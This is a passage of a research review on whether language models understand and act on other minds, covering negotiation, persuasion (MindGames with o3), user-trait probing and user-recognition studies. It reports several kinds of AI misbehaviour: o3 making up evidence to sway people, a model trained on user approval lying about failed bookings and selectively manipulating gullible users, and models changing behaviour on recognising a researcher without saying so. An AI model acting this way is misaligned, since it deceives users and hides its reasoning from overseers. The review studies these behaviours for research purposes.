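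The results with the list show that the capable models understood the rules and could mostly pick the right action once they knew who believed what. The list didn't help most of the seven weakest models. Even with it, the seven averaged 50.2% on true and false beliefs, although they had answered 86.4% of the questions about the teammate's knowledge correctly. Their difficulty was in choosing an action, much as it was for Llama-3 when its prompt contained the opponent's next move.

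Ackerman also checked whether long stories were hard to remember. Adding irrelevant events made little difference to models that didn't write out their reasoning, but adding events that changed what a player believed made them perform worse. This suggests that they were tracking beliefs to some extent. Each scenario requires only one decision, so the test can't show whether a model could keep tracking beliefs through a long joint task.

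### Guessing what a negotiating partner wants

In the household tasks, an agent usually has to share a fact, but a negotiator has to infer the other side's hidden priorities. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate 160 job offers and supply contracts. Each deal covered five issues, and each side had a private table of the points it would get for every possible outcome. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, so they could agree once they noticed this.

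The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but the deals were poor. Only one of the 154 was efficient, meaning that no change could have helped one side without hurting the other. In 76.6% of deals, the agents missed the best outcome on the issue where they agreed. A deal chosen at random from those both sides would accept would have done about as well on both counts. (People make this mistake too, often assuming that the other side must want the opposite of what they want.)

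After each negotiation, the researchers asked each agent what its partner's top priority was. The agents were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also asked each agent what its partner thought the agent's own top priority was. The agents' answers matched their partners' 72.5% of the time, even though the partners' answers were often wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track their partner's mental state.

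This conclusion is plausible, but the same model answered all of the questions, whichever models had negotiated. The 72.5% may therefore mainly show that a model reading the same transcript twice tends to reach the same conclusion, whichever side it is answering for. Having a different model answer for the partner would test this. The 51.2% is also hard to judge because the agents in some negotiations were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, so even a perfect reader would have missed some of those priorities.

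A more convincing test gave the same transcripts to a reader outside the negotiation with its own points table. The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's, but only 51.6% of the time when its table was the reverse. The evidence about the partner was identical, so the readers must have been partly attributing their own preferences to the partner. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference.

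Agents in the negotiations often lacked the relevant knowledge, so the results don't show a simple failure to use it. When asked afterwards, the agents identified the shared interest only 36.9% of the time. Deals in which agents answered more accurately about their partners lost about as much value as the others (20.0% against 21.3%), though they got the best outcome on the shared issue more often (26.7% against 18.8%). This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that understanding the partner led to better deals. The study also didn't separate inference from bargaining skill, which it could have done by giving some agents their partner's real priorities before the negotiation.

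### Signals without words

Partners can also show what they know by where they look and move. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on a treasure hunt in a virtual room. A guide knows which of two boxes holds the treasure, and a seeker has to end up next to that box. For ten rounds, both agents move, turn and change their facial expressions, and the seeker can ask a question after every third round. The guide is supposed to help the seeker in some trials and mislead it in others.

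The game had four versions, and each model played 50 trials of each. None of the 11 off-the-shelf vision-language models produced the expected outcome significantly more than half the time in any version. In almost all cases, the seeker's choice had no detectable connection to where the treasure was. The guides mostly gave no clear signals. InternVL-14B's guide was an exception. It usually moved and looked toward the treasure when it was supposed to help, but the model's seeker didn't follow.

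Despite the paper's title, the researchers didn't score beliefs separately, so the results can't show how much the models understood. The individual trials often point to more basic problems. One guide wrote that it would hint at the light brown box by moving toward it, but the box was on its left and it moved right. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the guide said where the treasure was and the seeker acknowledged this, then took one step toward the other box. InternVL-8B's guide signaled more clearly in the cooperative versions when a blank image replaced its view of the room, so the images apparently made its signaling worse.

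The researchers also tested PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a separate component for reasoning about other minds. It produced the expected outcome in 70% to 92% of trials. Yan and colleagues suggest that explicitly linking beliefs to actions may be enough for this kind of task. But PCM-LLM uses its language model only for conversation and chooses movements with ordinary code, so it also avoids confusing left and right. Its success shows that the game can be won, but not which component is responsible. The results are weak evidence about leading models, because the tested models had at most 15 billion parameters and no people played the game.

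### What the studies have in common

In all four studies, agents could talk sensibly about a shared task and still do badly at it. But the studies don't all show that the agents understood their partners and failed to use that understanding. Ackerman's capable models come closest to this pattern, though their main error was sharing too much. The negotiators often didn't know what their partners wanted, and nobody measured what the treasure hunters believed.

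In all four, models also act on guesses as if they were facts. Agent 1 guessed which cabinet was right and passed the guess on as an instruction. Ackerman's models often didn't recognize that their own information might be out of date. The readers of the negotiations filled gaps with their own preferences. One of the treasure seekers decided it preferred the dark brown box before the guide had done anything. Two of these examples are single episodes, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it would explain why the Sally-Anne test is a poor guide to joint work. In that test, the model has all the relevant information and only has to set some of it aside.

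Ackerman's list could help separate the possible causes of failure in *EnactToM*. Researchers could tell agent 0 that its partners don't know which cabinet is right, without telling the partners the answer. If agents then succeeded much more often, they had probably been failing to work out what their partners knew. Otherwise, the trouble would more likely be in planning or communication.

There is also evidence that a leading model can act on other agents' beliefs when it doesn't depend on equally capable partners. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues asked models to give a character a particular belief by moving objects and directing other people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although changes in context affected it more than them. GPT-5.4, a later model, solved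 3.3% of the hard household tasks. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but a contrast this large suggests that much of the difficulty in the household tasks comes from coordinating several agents who each know only part of what they need.

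## Persuading a live partner

The best way to persuade someone often depends on what that person knows and wants, so persuasion seems like a good test of functional theory of mind, except when an argument would work on almost anyone. In July 2025, Moore and colleagues introduced MindGames, a persuasion task designed to make such arguments useless.

### How a round of MindGames works

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, such as the safety of language models, how fast they develop and how much the public trusts them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader has up to eight messages to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

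Here is a round based on an example from Moore and colleagues, with numbers added to complete it. The target likes all three things, so an increase counts as +1 and a decrease as −1. Asterisks mark the effects the target doesn't know about.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | True total for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 2 |
| C | −1* | 0 | +1 | 0 |

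The target initially prefers C because, given what it knows, A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 1. The persuader wants it to choose A. If the persuader says that A speeds up development, A rises to 1 and ties with C. If it also says that C reduces safety, C drops to 0 and the target switches to A. But if it then mentions both of B's hidden benefits, B rises to 2 and the target chooses B. To win, the persuader has to disclose the first two facts and withhold the other two.

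In the original task, the target is a program called a rational bot. GPT-4o sorts each message into disclosures and questions, and fixed rules determine the reply. The bot answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but it never offers information unasked. It accepts every effect the persuader tells it about, ignores all other arguments, and keeps its earlier choice if two proposals tie. Its knowledge and values change from round to round, so no single argument works in every round.

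The task has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and a single message can win. There are only 16 ways to disclose or withhold four facts, and the persuader can work out what the target would choose in each case. In the hidden version, the persuader has to ask about the target's knowledge and values before it can choose which facts to disclose. Moore and colleagues treat success in this version as the sign of planning theory of mind.

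Choosing among three proposals might suggest a one-in-three chance of winning, but a persuader that discloses facts at random does much worse. Two of the nine facts are needed, two are harmful, and five make no difference. If the persuader states n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is:

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the probability of never stating a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the probability that both needed facts have come up, given that no harmful one has. The highest value is 7.5%, at n = 6. For the bot experiments, the researchers used a rounder, more demanding baseline of 10%.

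A slightly cleverer persuader could beat that baseline without considering the target's beliefs or values. It could state facts one at a time in random order, ask after each one which proposal the target now prefers, and stop when the target picks the persuader's proposal. It would win whenever both needed facts came up before either harmful one, which happens one time in six. So a score a little above 10% would be weak evidence of planning theory of mind.

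### The first results

The 2025 study compared several language models with 124 people. In the revealed version, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games, and people won 22% of theirs. In the hidden version, people won 29%, while o1-preview was not significantly above the 10% baseline (the paper's figures are consistent with a score anywhere from 10% to 20%). DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of its revealed games, while three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, won 20% or less. None of these models did well in the hidden version.

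The models tended to disclose facts before asking questions. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything they needed to know, while no model did so in more than 23%. People also benefited from longer conversations. They had won no games after one message, 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

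Moore and colleagues then changed the hidden version in several ways, with 20 games each. When the prompt included a perfectly played game, o1-preview won 60% of games. When it had to choose explicitly on every turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about as often as in the revealed version. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help.

Twenty games is a small sample, but a rise to 80% is too large to put down to luck. It suggests that o1-preview could ask the right questions and reason from the answers, but didn't do so on its own when it could write freely. By contrast, the GPT-4o and Llama models asked more questions in the modified versions, in some cases in every game, but won no more often.

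### Three experiments with o3

In February 2026, Moore and colleagues repeated the bot experiment with o3, reusing the earlier human scores, and added two experiments with human targets. In the first, they assigned each target a set of likes and dislikes and paid a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the second, targets chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey, so the persuader could also try to change what the target cared about.

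These are the percentages of games that each kind of persuader won:

| Target | Version | o3 | People | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6 | 29 | Yes |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65 | 22 | Yes |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51 | 34 | No |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66 | 35 | Yes |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43 | 37 | No |
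| Person with own values | Revealed | 94 | 54 | Borderline |

The last difference is significant on its own (p = 0.013) but just misses the 0.05 threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051).

Against the bot in the hidden version, o3 did about as well as a persuader choosing facts at random. It disclosed about five facts per game, and disclosing five at random would win 7% of the time. Against people, it did far better than chance in both versions.

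Seeing the target's knowledge and values made no significant difference to human persuaders in any experiment. For o3, it made a very large difference against the bot and no significant difference against people with assigned values. Against people with their own values, o3's score rose from 43% to 94%, but that result comes from very few games.

The researchers excluded every game in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't fit the target's assigned or estimated values. This removed half of the completed games with assigned values and 61% of those with people's own values. In the group that produced the 94% figure, it removed 65 of 83 games, and o3 won 17 of the remaining 18.

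In the experiment with people's own values, the exclusions also removed 75% of o3's games but 49% of those with human persuaders. A persuader can't influence a choice the target makes before the first message, so the two groups of targets probably differed from the start. That makes the comparison between persuaders less reliable.

Moore and colleagues reran their tests with the excluded games included. In the experiment with people's own values, o3's lead over human persuaders was then significant in both versions, but its gain from seeing the target's values was no longer significant. The data therefore support the claim that o3 is at least as persuasive as an ordinary person in this task, but don't establish that it persuades real people better when it knows what they value.

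### How o3 persuaded people

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning theory of mind. Part of their evidence is how often each persuader asked about the target's knowledge or values and how many facts it disclosed. These are the averages per game in the hidden version:

| Target | Persuader | Questions | Facts disclosed | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6 |
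| Rational bot | People | 6.1 | 2.5 | 29 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 51 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 1.6 | 1.9 | 34 |
| Person with own values | o3 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 43 |
| Person with own values | People | 1.3 | 2.6 | 37 |

In every experiment, o3 disclosed about twice as many facts as people did. It asked human targets almost no questions but still won about half of those games. In the experiment with assigned values, it asked more questions when it could already see the answers (2.2 per game) than when it couldn't (0.4).

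The counts are less convincing for the bot experiment, where o3 asked more than three-quarters as many questions as people did. The timing of the questions may have mattered more than their number. In one published game, o3 stated four effects in its first message and didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message. The bot disliked all three things, so o3 had opened by giving it reasons to reject A. o3 then made up sizes for the effects so that the totals favored A, but this made no difference to the bot.

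The researchers got stronger evidence by working out what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. So most of the successful persuasion, by both o3 and people, didn't come from finding the right two facts.

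The replay figures are probably a little too low, because GPT-4o misses some disclosures. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that contained one. If it missed a quarter of the needed facts, the true figure would still be only 3% or 4%, far below 51%.

It is less clear what did persuade the targets. Gullibility can't explain much of the result in the experiment with assigned values, where targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games. In another 20%, they made a different but equally good choice, given the information they had. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's. Some targets may have gone along with the persuader when doing so left them no worse off, whereas the bot always sticks with its first choice in a tie.

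Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded with people who had their own values by flooding the conversation with information. Their additional analysis offers little support for this. The number of different facts disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment with human targets. Longer messages were associated with less success when people were assigned values, and had no clear association with success when people had their own.

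Invented evidence may have helped o3 persuade people. The proposals specify only whether something increases, decreases or stays the same. In the published conversations, o3 persuaded one target after telling them that ocean turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, and another after telling them that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The bot would ignore such details, and the counts of disclosed facts leave them out, but they could easily sway a person who has no way to check them. The researchers could test this by blocking any claim that isn't in the proposals, or by giving human persuaders the same details to use.

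### Why o3 failed against the bot

Moore and colleagues think that people used a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 relied on associations. They acknowledge that the scores can't prove this, because o3 could also have failed for other reasons, including weak planning, limited memory or poor tracking of who knows what.

A persuader may have to remember up to 17 pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many people never fully understood the instructions. Some people won all five of their games and others won none. Memory for the facts can't be o3's main problem, though, because it won 65% of the revealed games, which involve the same proposals and values. In the hidden version, the persuader must also ask questions, remember the answers and wait before disclosing anything.

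Simple associations also don't easily explain the high score in the revealed version, because the right pair of facts changes from round to round and the persuader has to work out how each fact would change the target's choice. That requires a small causal model, although the same calculation would work if the target were a spreadsheet. The result shows that o3 can use information about a target's beliefs and values when it has that information.

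o3 may have been at a disadvantage because the bot doesn't volunteer information. People usually volunteer what matters to them, and the human targets shared about as much as the bot did even though persuaders asked them far fewer questions. A model that learned from human conversation may expect this. However, whenever a message contains neither a disclosure nor a question that the bot recognizes, the bot replies that it will answer questions about what it knows or likes, which should prompt an attentive persuader to ask.

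People being more helpful targets also can't fully explain o3's success with them. If they had told o3 what it needed to know to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot in the replays too.

The most informative missing test would make o3 choose explicitly between asking and disclosing, the format in which o1-preview won most hidden games. If o3 also won most of them, its failure would reflect a lack of initiative rather than of understanding. There appear to be no published MindGames results for models newer than o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so it is unknown whether current models ask first.

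### How much does knowing the person help?

Much larger experiments also suggest that a model needs little information about people to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

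Three methods tailored the conversation to the person. The simplest added the person's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, to the prompt. The others trained models to persuade, or to select persuasive replies, using this information along with age, gender, political party and other details. On average, tailoring increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

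Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that depend on the listener did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which appeals to the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the person's experiences. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which fits the suspicion that invented details helped o3.

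The models may still have adapted to the people they persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that got information about the person in advance with models that didn't, but both could learn about the person during the conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Replying to a person's objections could explain this advantage, but so could the larger number of claims that fit into a conversation. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people a conversation that the model had with someone else.

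Other studies of tailoring have had conflicting results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so acting on a mistaken idea of someone can be worse than having no idea of them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies in this field almost always report whether people changed their minds without measuring the psychological process behind the change.

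A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that live information about a person may help a model persuade them more than a profile does. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size after each reply. People moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with these measurements and in 12 of 46 without them.

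The measurements came with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the instruction may have helped as much as the data. A good test would be to keep the instruction but give the model another person's heart rate. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% otherwise. A persuader that asks few questions may be getting its information in another way, so the number of questions is an imperfect measure of how much it adapts.

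### Changing beliefs without talking

A system can also change what someone believes by controlling what that person sees. In the June 2026 study by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 did this better than people. The study reverses the Sally-Anne test by giving the model a belief to bring about rather than one to infer.

For example, the goal might be for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really at reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine up to three such goals. Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen.

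Each task also has a question version. The model reads a story that leads to the same beliefs and answers questions about them, and it passes only if all its answers are right. This allows an unusually direct comparison between literal and functional theory of mind. These are the percentages of the 440 false-belief tasks that each passed:

| | Answering questions | Bringing the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
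| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| *People* | *Not tested* | 54.8 |

Of these four models, the best and worst at answering questions switched ranks when they had to act. GPT-5 completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers barely predicted which beliefs it could bring about.

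Slater and colleagues suggest that tasks may be easier for models when they can act, because companies increasingly train them as agents. There are also simpler possible explanations. A model that acts can choose a plan that is easy for it to follow, whereas a model that answers questions has to follow a story that a program generated. The acting model also gets a new allowance of reasoning at each step. Asking GPT-5 about the stories its own actions produced would show whether it understood what it had done.

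All the models and the people had more trouble bringing about false beliefs than true ones. This is probably because a character only has to see how things are to form a true belief, while a false belief also requires keeping the character from seeing what changes.

The comparison with people is rough, because the 40 participants used a drag-and-drop display and the models worked in text. The task also doesn't test o3's main difficulty, which was finding out what someone else believes and wants. Everyone starts in the same room, so the model never has to find out what a character already believes, and the characters have no wishes to learn about. GPT-5's success is therefore closer to o3's success in the revealed version of MindGames than to success in the hidden version. A harder version of this task could give characters beliefs from before the model arrived and let the model ask about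 them before moving anything.

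## What models represent about their users and whether they act on it

In the persuasion experiments, researchers could judge what o3 had inferred about a target only from the messages o3 sent, and counting its questions was a crude measure. With open models, researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. Much of this research studies what a chat model has inferred about its user and whether the inference affects how the model treats them.

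### Reading a trait and changing it

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Probes, which Sobotka and colleagues used on game-playing models, are simple classifiers that predict a property from these numbers. To build a probe for income, researchers collect conversations with users whose income they know, record the numbers at the end of each conversation, and train the probe to predict income from them. If the probe also works on new conversations, the numbers contain information about income.

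Finding information about a user in a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. If a user mentions overdue rent, anyone who reads the conversation can infer something about her income. The model's internal activity preserves much of what she wrote, so a probe may find her income there even if the model's answers never depend on it.

Steering tests whether they do. Researchers average the model's activity over conversations with poorer users, do the same for richer users, and subtract one average from the other. They add the difference to the activity while the model is answering:

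h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, v is the difference, and α sets the strength of the push. If the model now suggests cheaper hotels in reply to the same question, its answer depends on that part of the activity. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so researchers compare the result with that of a random push of the same size. Steering can also put a network into a state that no real conversation would produce, so removing a signal that arose in a real conversation is better evidence of what the model normally does.

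### How much the wording gives away

In 2024, a team used probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, to build a dashboard for chatbot users. It showed what the model had apparently inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change these inferences. The probes were right at least 94% of the time.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of that accuracy comes from the text alone. Garg trained classifiers on short strings of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model at all. These are the percentages of correct answers:

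| Trait | Guessing | Wording alone | Dashboard's probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 |

Garg measures how much a probe adds as a share of the room left above the wording score:

share = (probe − wording) / (1 − wording)

The share is 0.27 for gender and negative for education. The wording predicts age so well that a perfect probe could beat it by only two points. The probe scores therefore don't show whether Llama had a model of its user.

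The main problem is that the conversations were written by language models playing users with assigned traits. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that the clues to those traits are mostly the writing model's own stereotypes. Some of the clues are specific to the model that wrote them. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy on gender was only 76%.

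At least one probe passes Garg's check. A well-known network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A classifier that uses where each disc was placed but ignores flips gets about 80% of the squares right. A probe of the network gets 99%, so the network must track the flips.

### What users state and what models infer

Neplenbroek's group built 14,000 conversations from templates to control the clues about the user. In some, the simulated user starts by stating an identity ("I am a 16-year-old"). In all of them, the user asks for advice in six more rounds, on topics that are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical, such as beer for men. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained their probes only on the introductions, so the probes couldn't learn to associate beer with men.

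When users stated their identity and kept to neutral topics, all three models largely retained it. Probes identified it correctly more than 90% of the time in Llama throughout the conversation, but their accuracy for age in OLMo fell to 67% by the end. Some models wouldn't state the user's identity when asked, even though their internal activity still encoded it. Their answers understated what they had retained, whereas with Sally and Mary, models' answers made them look more capable than their behavior did.

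When users didn't state an identity, the models inferred one from stereotypes, especially for gender and race. They sometimes did this even when users had stated their identity. For example, a model could represent a user who discussed clothing design as a woman even though he had said he was a man. Steering the models' internal activity toward the stated identity countered this.

Probes trained on plain statements of identity may be unreliable in real conversations, however. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that opened with a cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural chats, where the model's own inference about the user counted as the correct answer. Probes trained on natural chats scored about 0.7 on such chats. A probe can evidently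 learn to recognize a cue without learning how the model represents users who don't give one.

This weakens the probe evidence in the stereotype study, but Neplenbroek and colleagues also used a measure that needs no probe. They added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and checked which group the model assigned the highest probability as the next word. This measure also showed that the models retained the identities users had stated.

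Ordinary probes are also limited to the traits someone has decided to look for. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained one system to compress a model's activity into a short list of concepts and another to answer questions about the model's behavior from that list. This method can find user traits that nobody specified. But predicting behavior from the activity doesn't show that a trait on the list caused the behavior.

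### Changing the inferred trait

Holmov and colleagues looked for a part of the activity that they could both read and rewrite. They used two copies each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. One copy read a conversation, and a component compressed its activity into 128 numbers. Another component added these numbers to the activity of the second copy, which had seen only a multiple-choice question about the user. They trained both components until the second copy answered as the model would have after reading the conversation.

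The researchers could then edit the 128 numbers, for example to make the model treat a user it had taken for a man as a woman, and ask it about the user again. In Llama, the best edits changed 78% of answers to the intended value. Ordinary steering, without the compression, changed 21%, and random pushes changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, and in Qwen random pushes changed 27% of answers.

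Editing one trait in Llama also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a different answer about a user's education might justify a different answer about income.

The 78% measures what the model reports about its user, which is literal theory of mind. It is also close to what the researchers trained the components to achieve. There is less evidence about how the model treats its user. In published examples, an edit changed the main character of a story or the film the model recommended. The researchers also found that a model's impression of a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

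Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured more directly how what models represent about users relates to how they treat them. They gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in a demographic cue. The cue shifted a signal in the models' activity, and the size of the shift correlated with the change in the models' recommendations (up to 0.87). Removing the signal often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. This is the best evidence here that chat models act on what they infer about users, because the signal came from the conversation rather than from the researchers.

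The signals are hard to separate, though. When a conversation contained several cues, the models' internal signals for those cues roughly added up, but the cues' effects on the recommendations didn't. Whether researchers could remove one trait's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the trait.

### Recognizing the user without mentioning it

Leading commercial models are closed, so outside researchers mostly have to study their behavior. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, a programming tool that gives the model the user's email address. They varied the address and a short note about the user across 280 identities, including 70 well-known AI researchers and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks, such as having Claude estimate its chance of solving a difficult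 problem, had nothing to do with who was asking.

Claude's estimates were 1.5 percentage points lower on average for the well-known researchers than for ordinary users, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average effects are small, but some individuals produced larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as it had just said. Invented people with the same employers as the famous researchers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the person mattered.

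The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and the drop was significant in 16. In the main runs, Claude mentioned recognizing the user in its written reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials. Among the newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed their behavior but almost never mentioned the user.

Here models act on something about the user without reporting it, the reverse of what they did with their partner in the rock-paper-scissors experiments. But a name may change an answer simply because of its associations in the training text, and nothing in the experiment required Claude to work out what Askell believed or wanted. The shifts also had no obvious benefit for anyone, so they are evidence that Claude treated users differently, not that it adapted to them skillfully.

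### Training on user approval

*Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that to deceive people, an AI system has to know what they will find believable. A system that infers a lot about its users is therefore better able to manipulate them. Whether it would do so depends partly on what training rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested user approval as a reward, which companies have an obvious interest in.

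They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It talked with simulated users, which were also language models, and received a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what had earned approval, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising. There were four settings:

| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | To encourage harmful habits that the user wanted to keep |
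| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky decision | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | To agree with any view, however extreme |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all cases. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, described as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, approved when it told them what they wanted to hear. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and behave harmfully toward them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

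Giving everyone sound advice would already have pleased 98% of these users, so treating the other 2% differently could improve the model's results only slightly. The model still learned to do so during training. This is good functional theory of mind by the definitions of Riemer and colleagues, because no single way of answering pleases both groups and the model adapted its answers to each.

The model may have done this without understanding anyone. The users' descriptions contained the clue, so it could have learned to respond to certain words. The targeting also emerged when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible, but some other difference between the groups would then have served as the clue. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. They didn't examine the model's internal activity, so probes and steering could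 still show whether it had formed a general idea of who is easy to influence.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests of flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users, because those tests don't involve the users it had learned to treat differently.

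No real people took part, and the results depend on the assumption that some users reward answers that harm them. The researchers found similar behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these also date from 2024. The experiment shows what models can learn from this kind of reward, but it doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots have learned it.

### Shared components for beliefs and indirect speech

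A chatbot also has to interpret what its users mean, which may depend on the same mechanisms as answering theory-of-mind questions. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They first gave 48 models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about nonliteral language, such as irony and indirect requests. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted scores on nonliteral language better than general language tests did.

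A correlation like this could just mean that better models are better at everything. So the researchers used a method from brain imaging to look for shared components in 20 of the models. They compared each unit's activity on stories about false beliefs with its activity on similar stories that involve no beliefs, such as one about an out-of-date bus schedule. They did the same with other pairs of stories, including some about economic games. They then zeroed the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units, and retested the model. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that responded least differently.

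Zeroing the belief units lowered performance on both theory of mind and indirect language, but only slightly more than zeroing the comparison units did. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, zeroing the belief units lowered theory of mind performance by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than zeroing the comparison units did. For indirect language, the drop was 0.30, which was 0.07 more. If these estimates are accurate, zeroing units that hardly respond to beliefs caused about three-quarters as much damage on both tasks.

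The result also depended on which stories the researchers used to find the units. Only three of the eight selection methods did more damage than the comparison, whether clearly or marginally. None of the three used stories about what a speaker intends, which should have been the most relevant to indirect language.

Zeroing belief units also hurt the models' ability to track objects, for example which item is in which box. A false-belief story requires this kind of tracking, so the shared units may track who and what is where without representing beliefs. Setting units to zero can show that a task depends on them, but not what they compute. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Their tests were all spectator tests, so the study can't show whether the same units affect how a model treats its own user.

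### Three explanations for the gap

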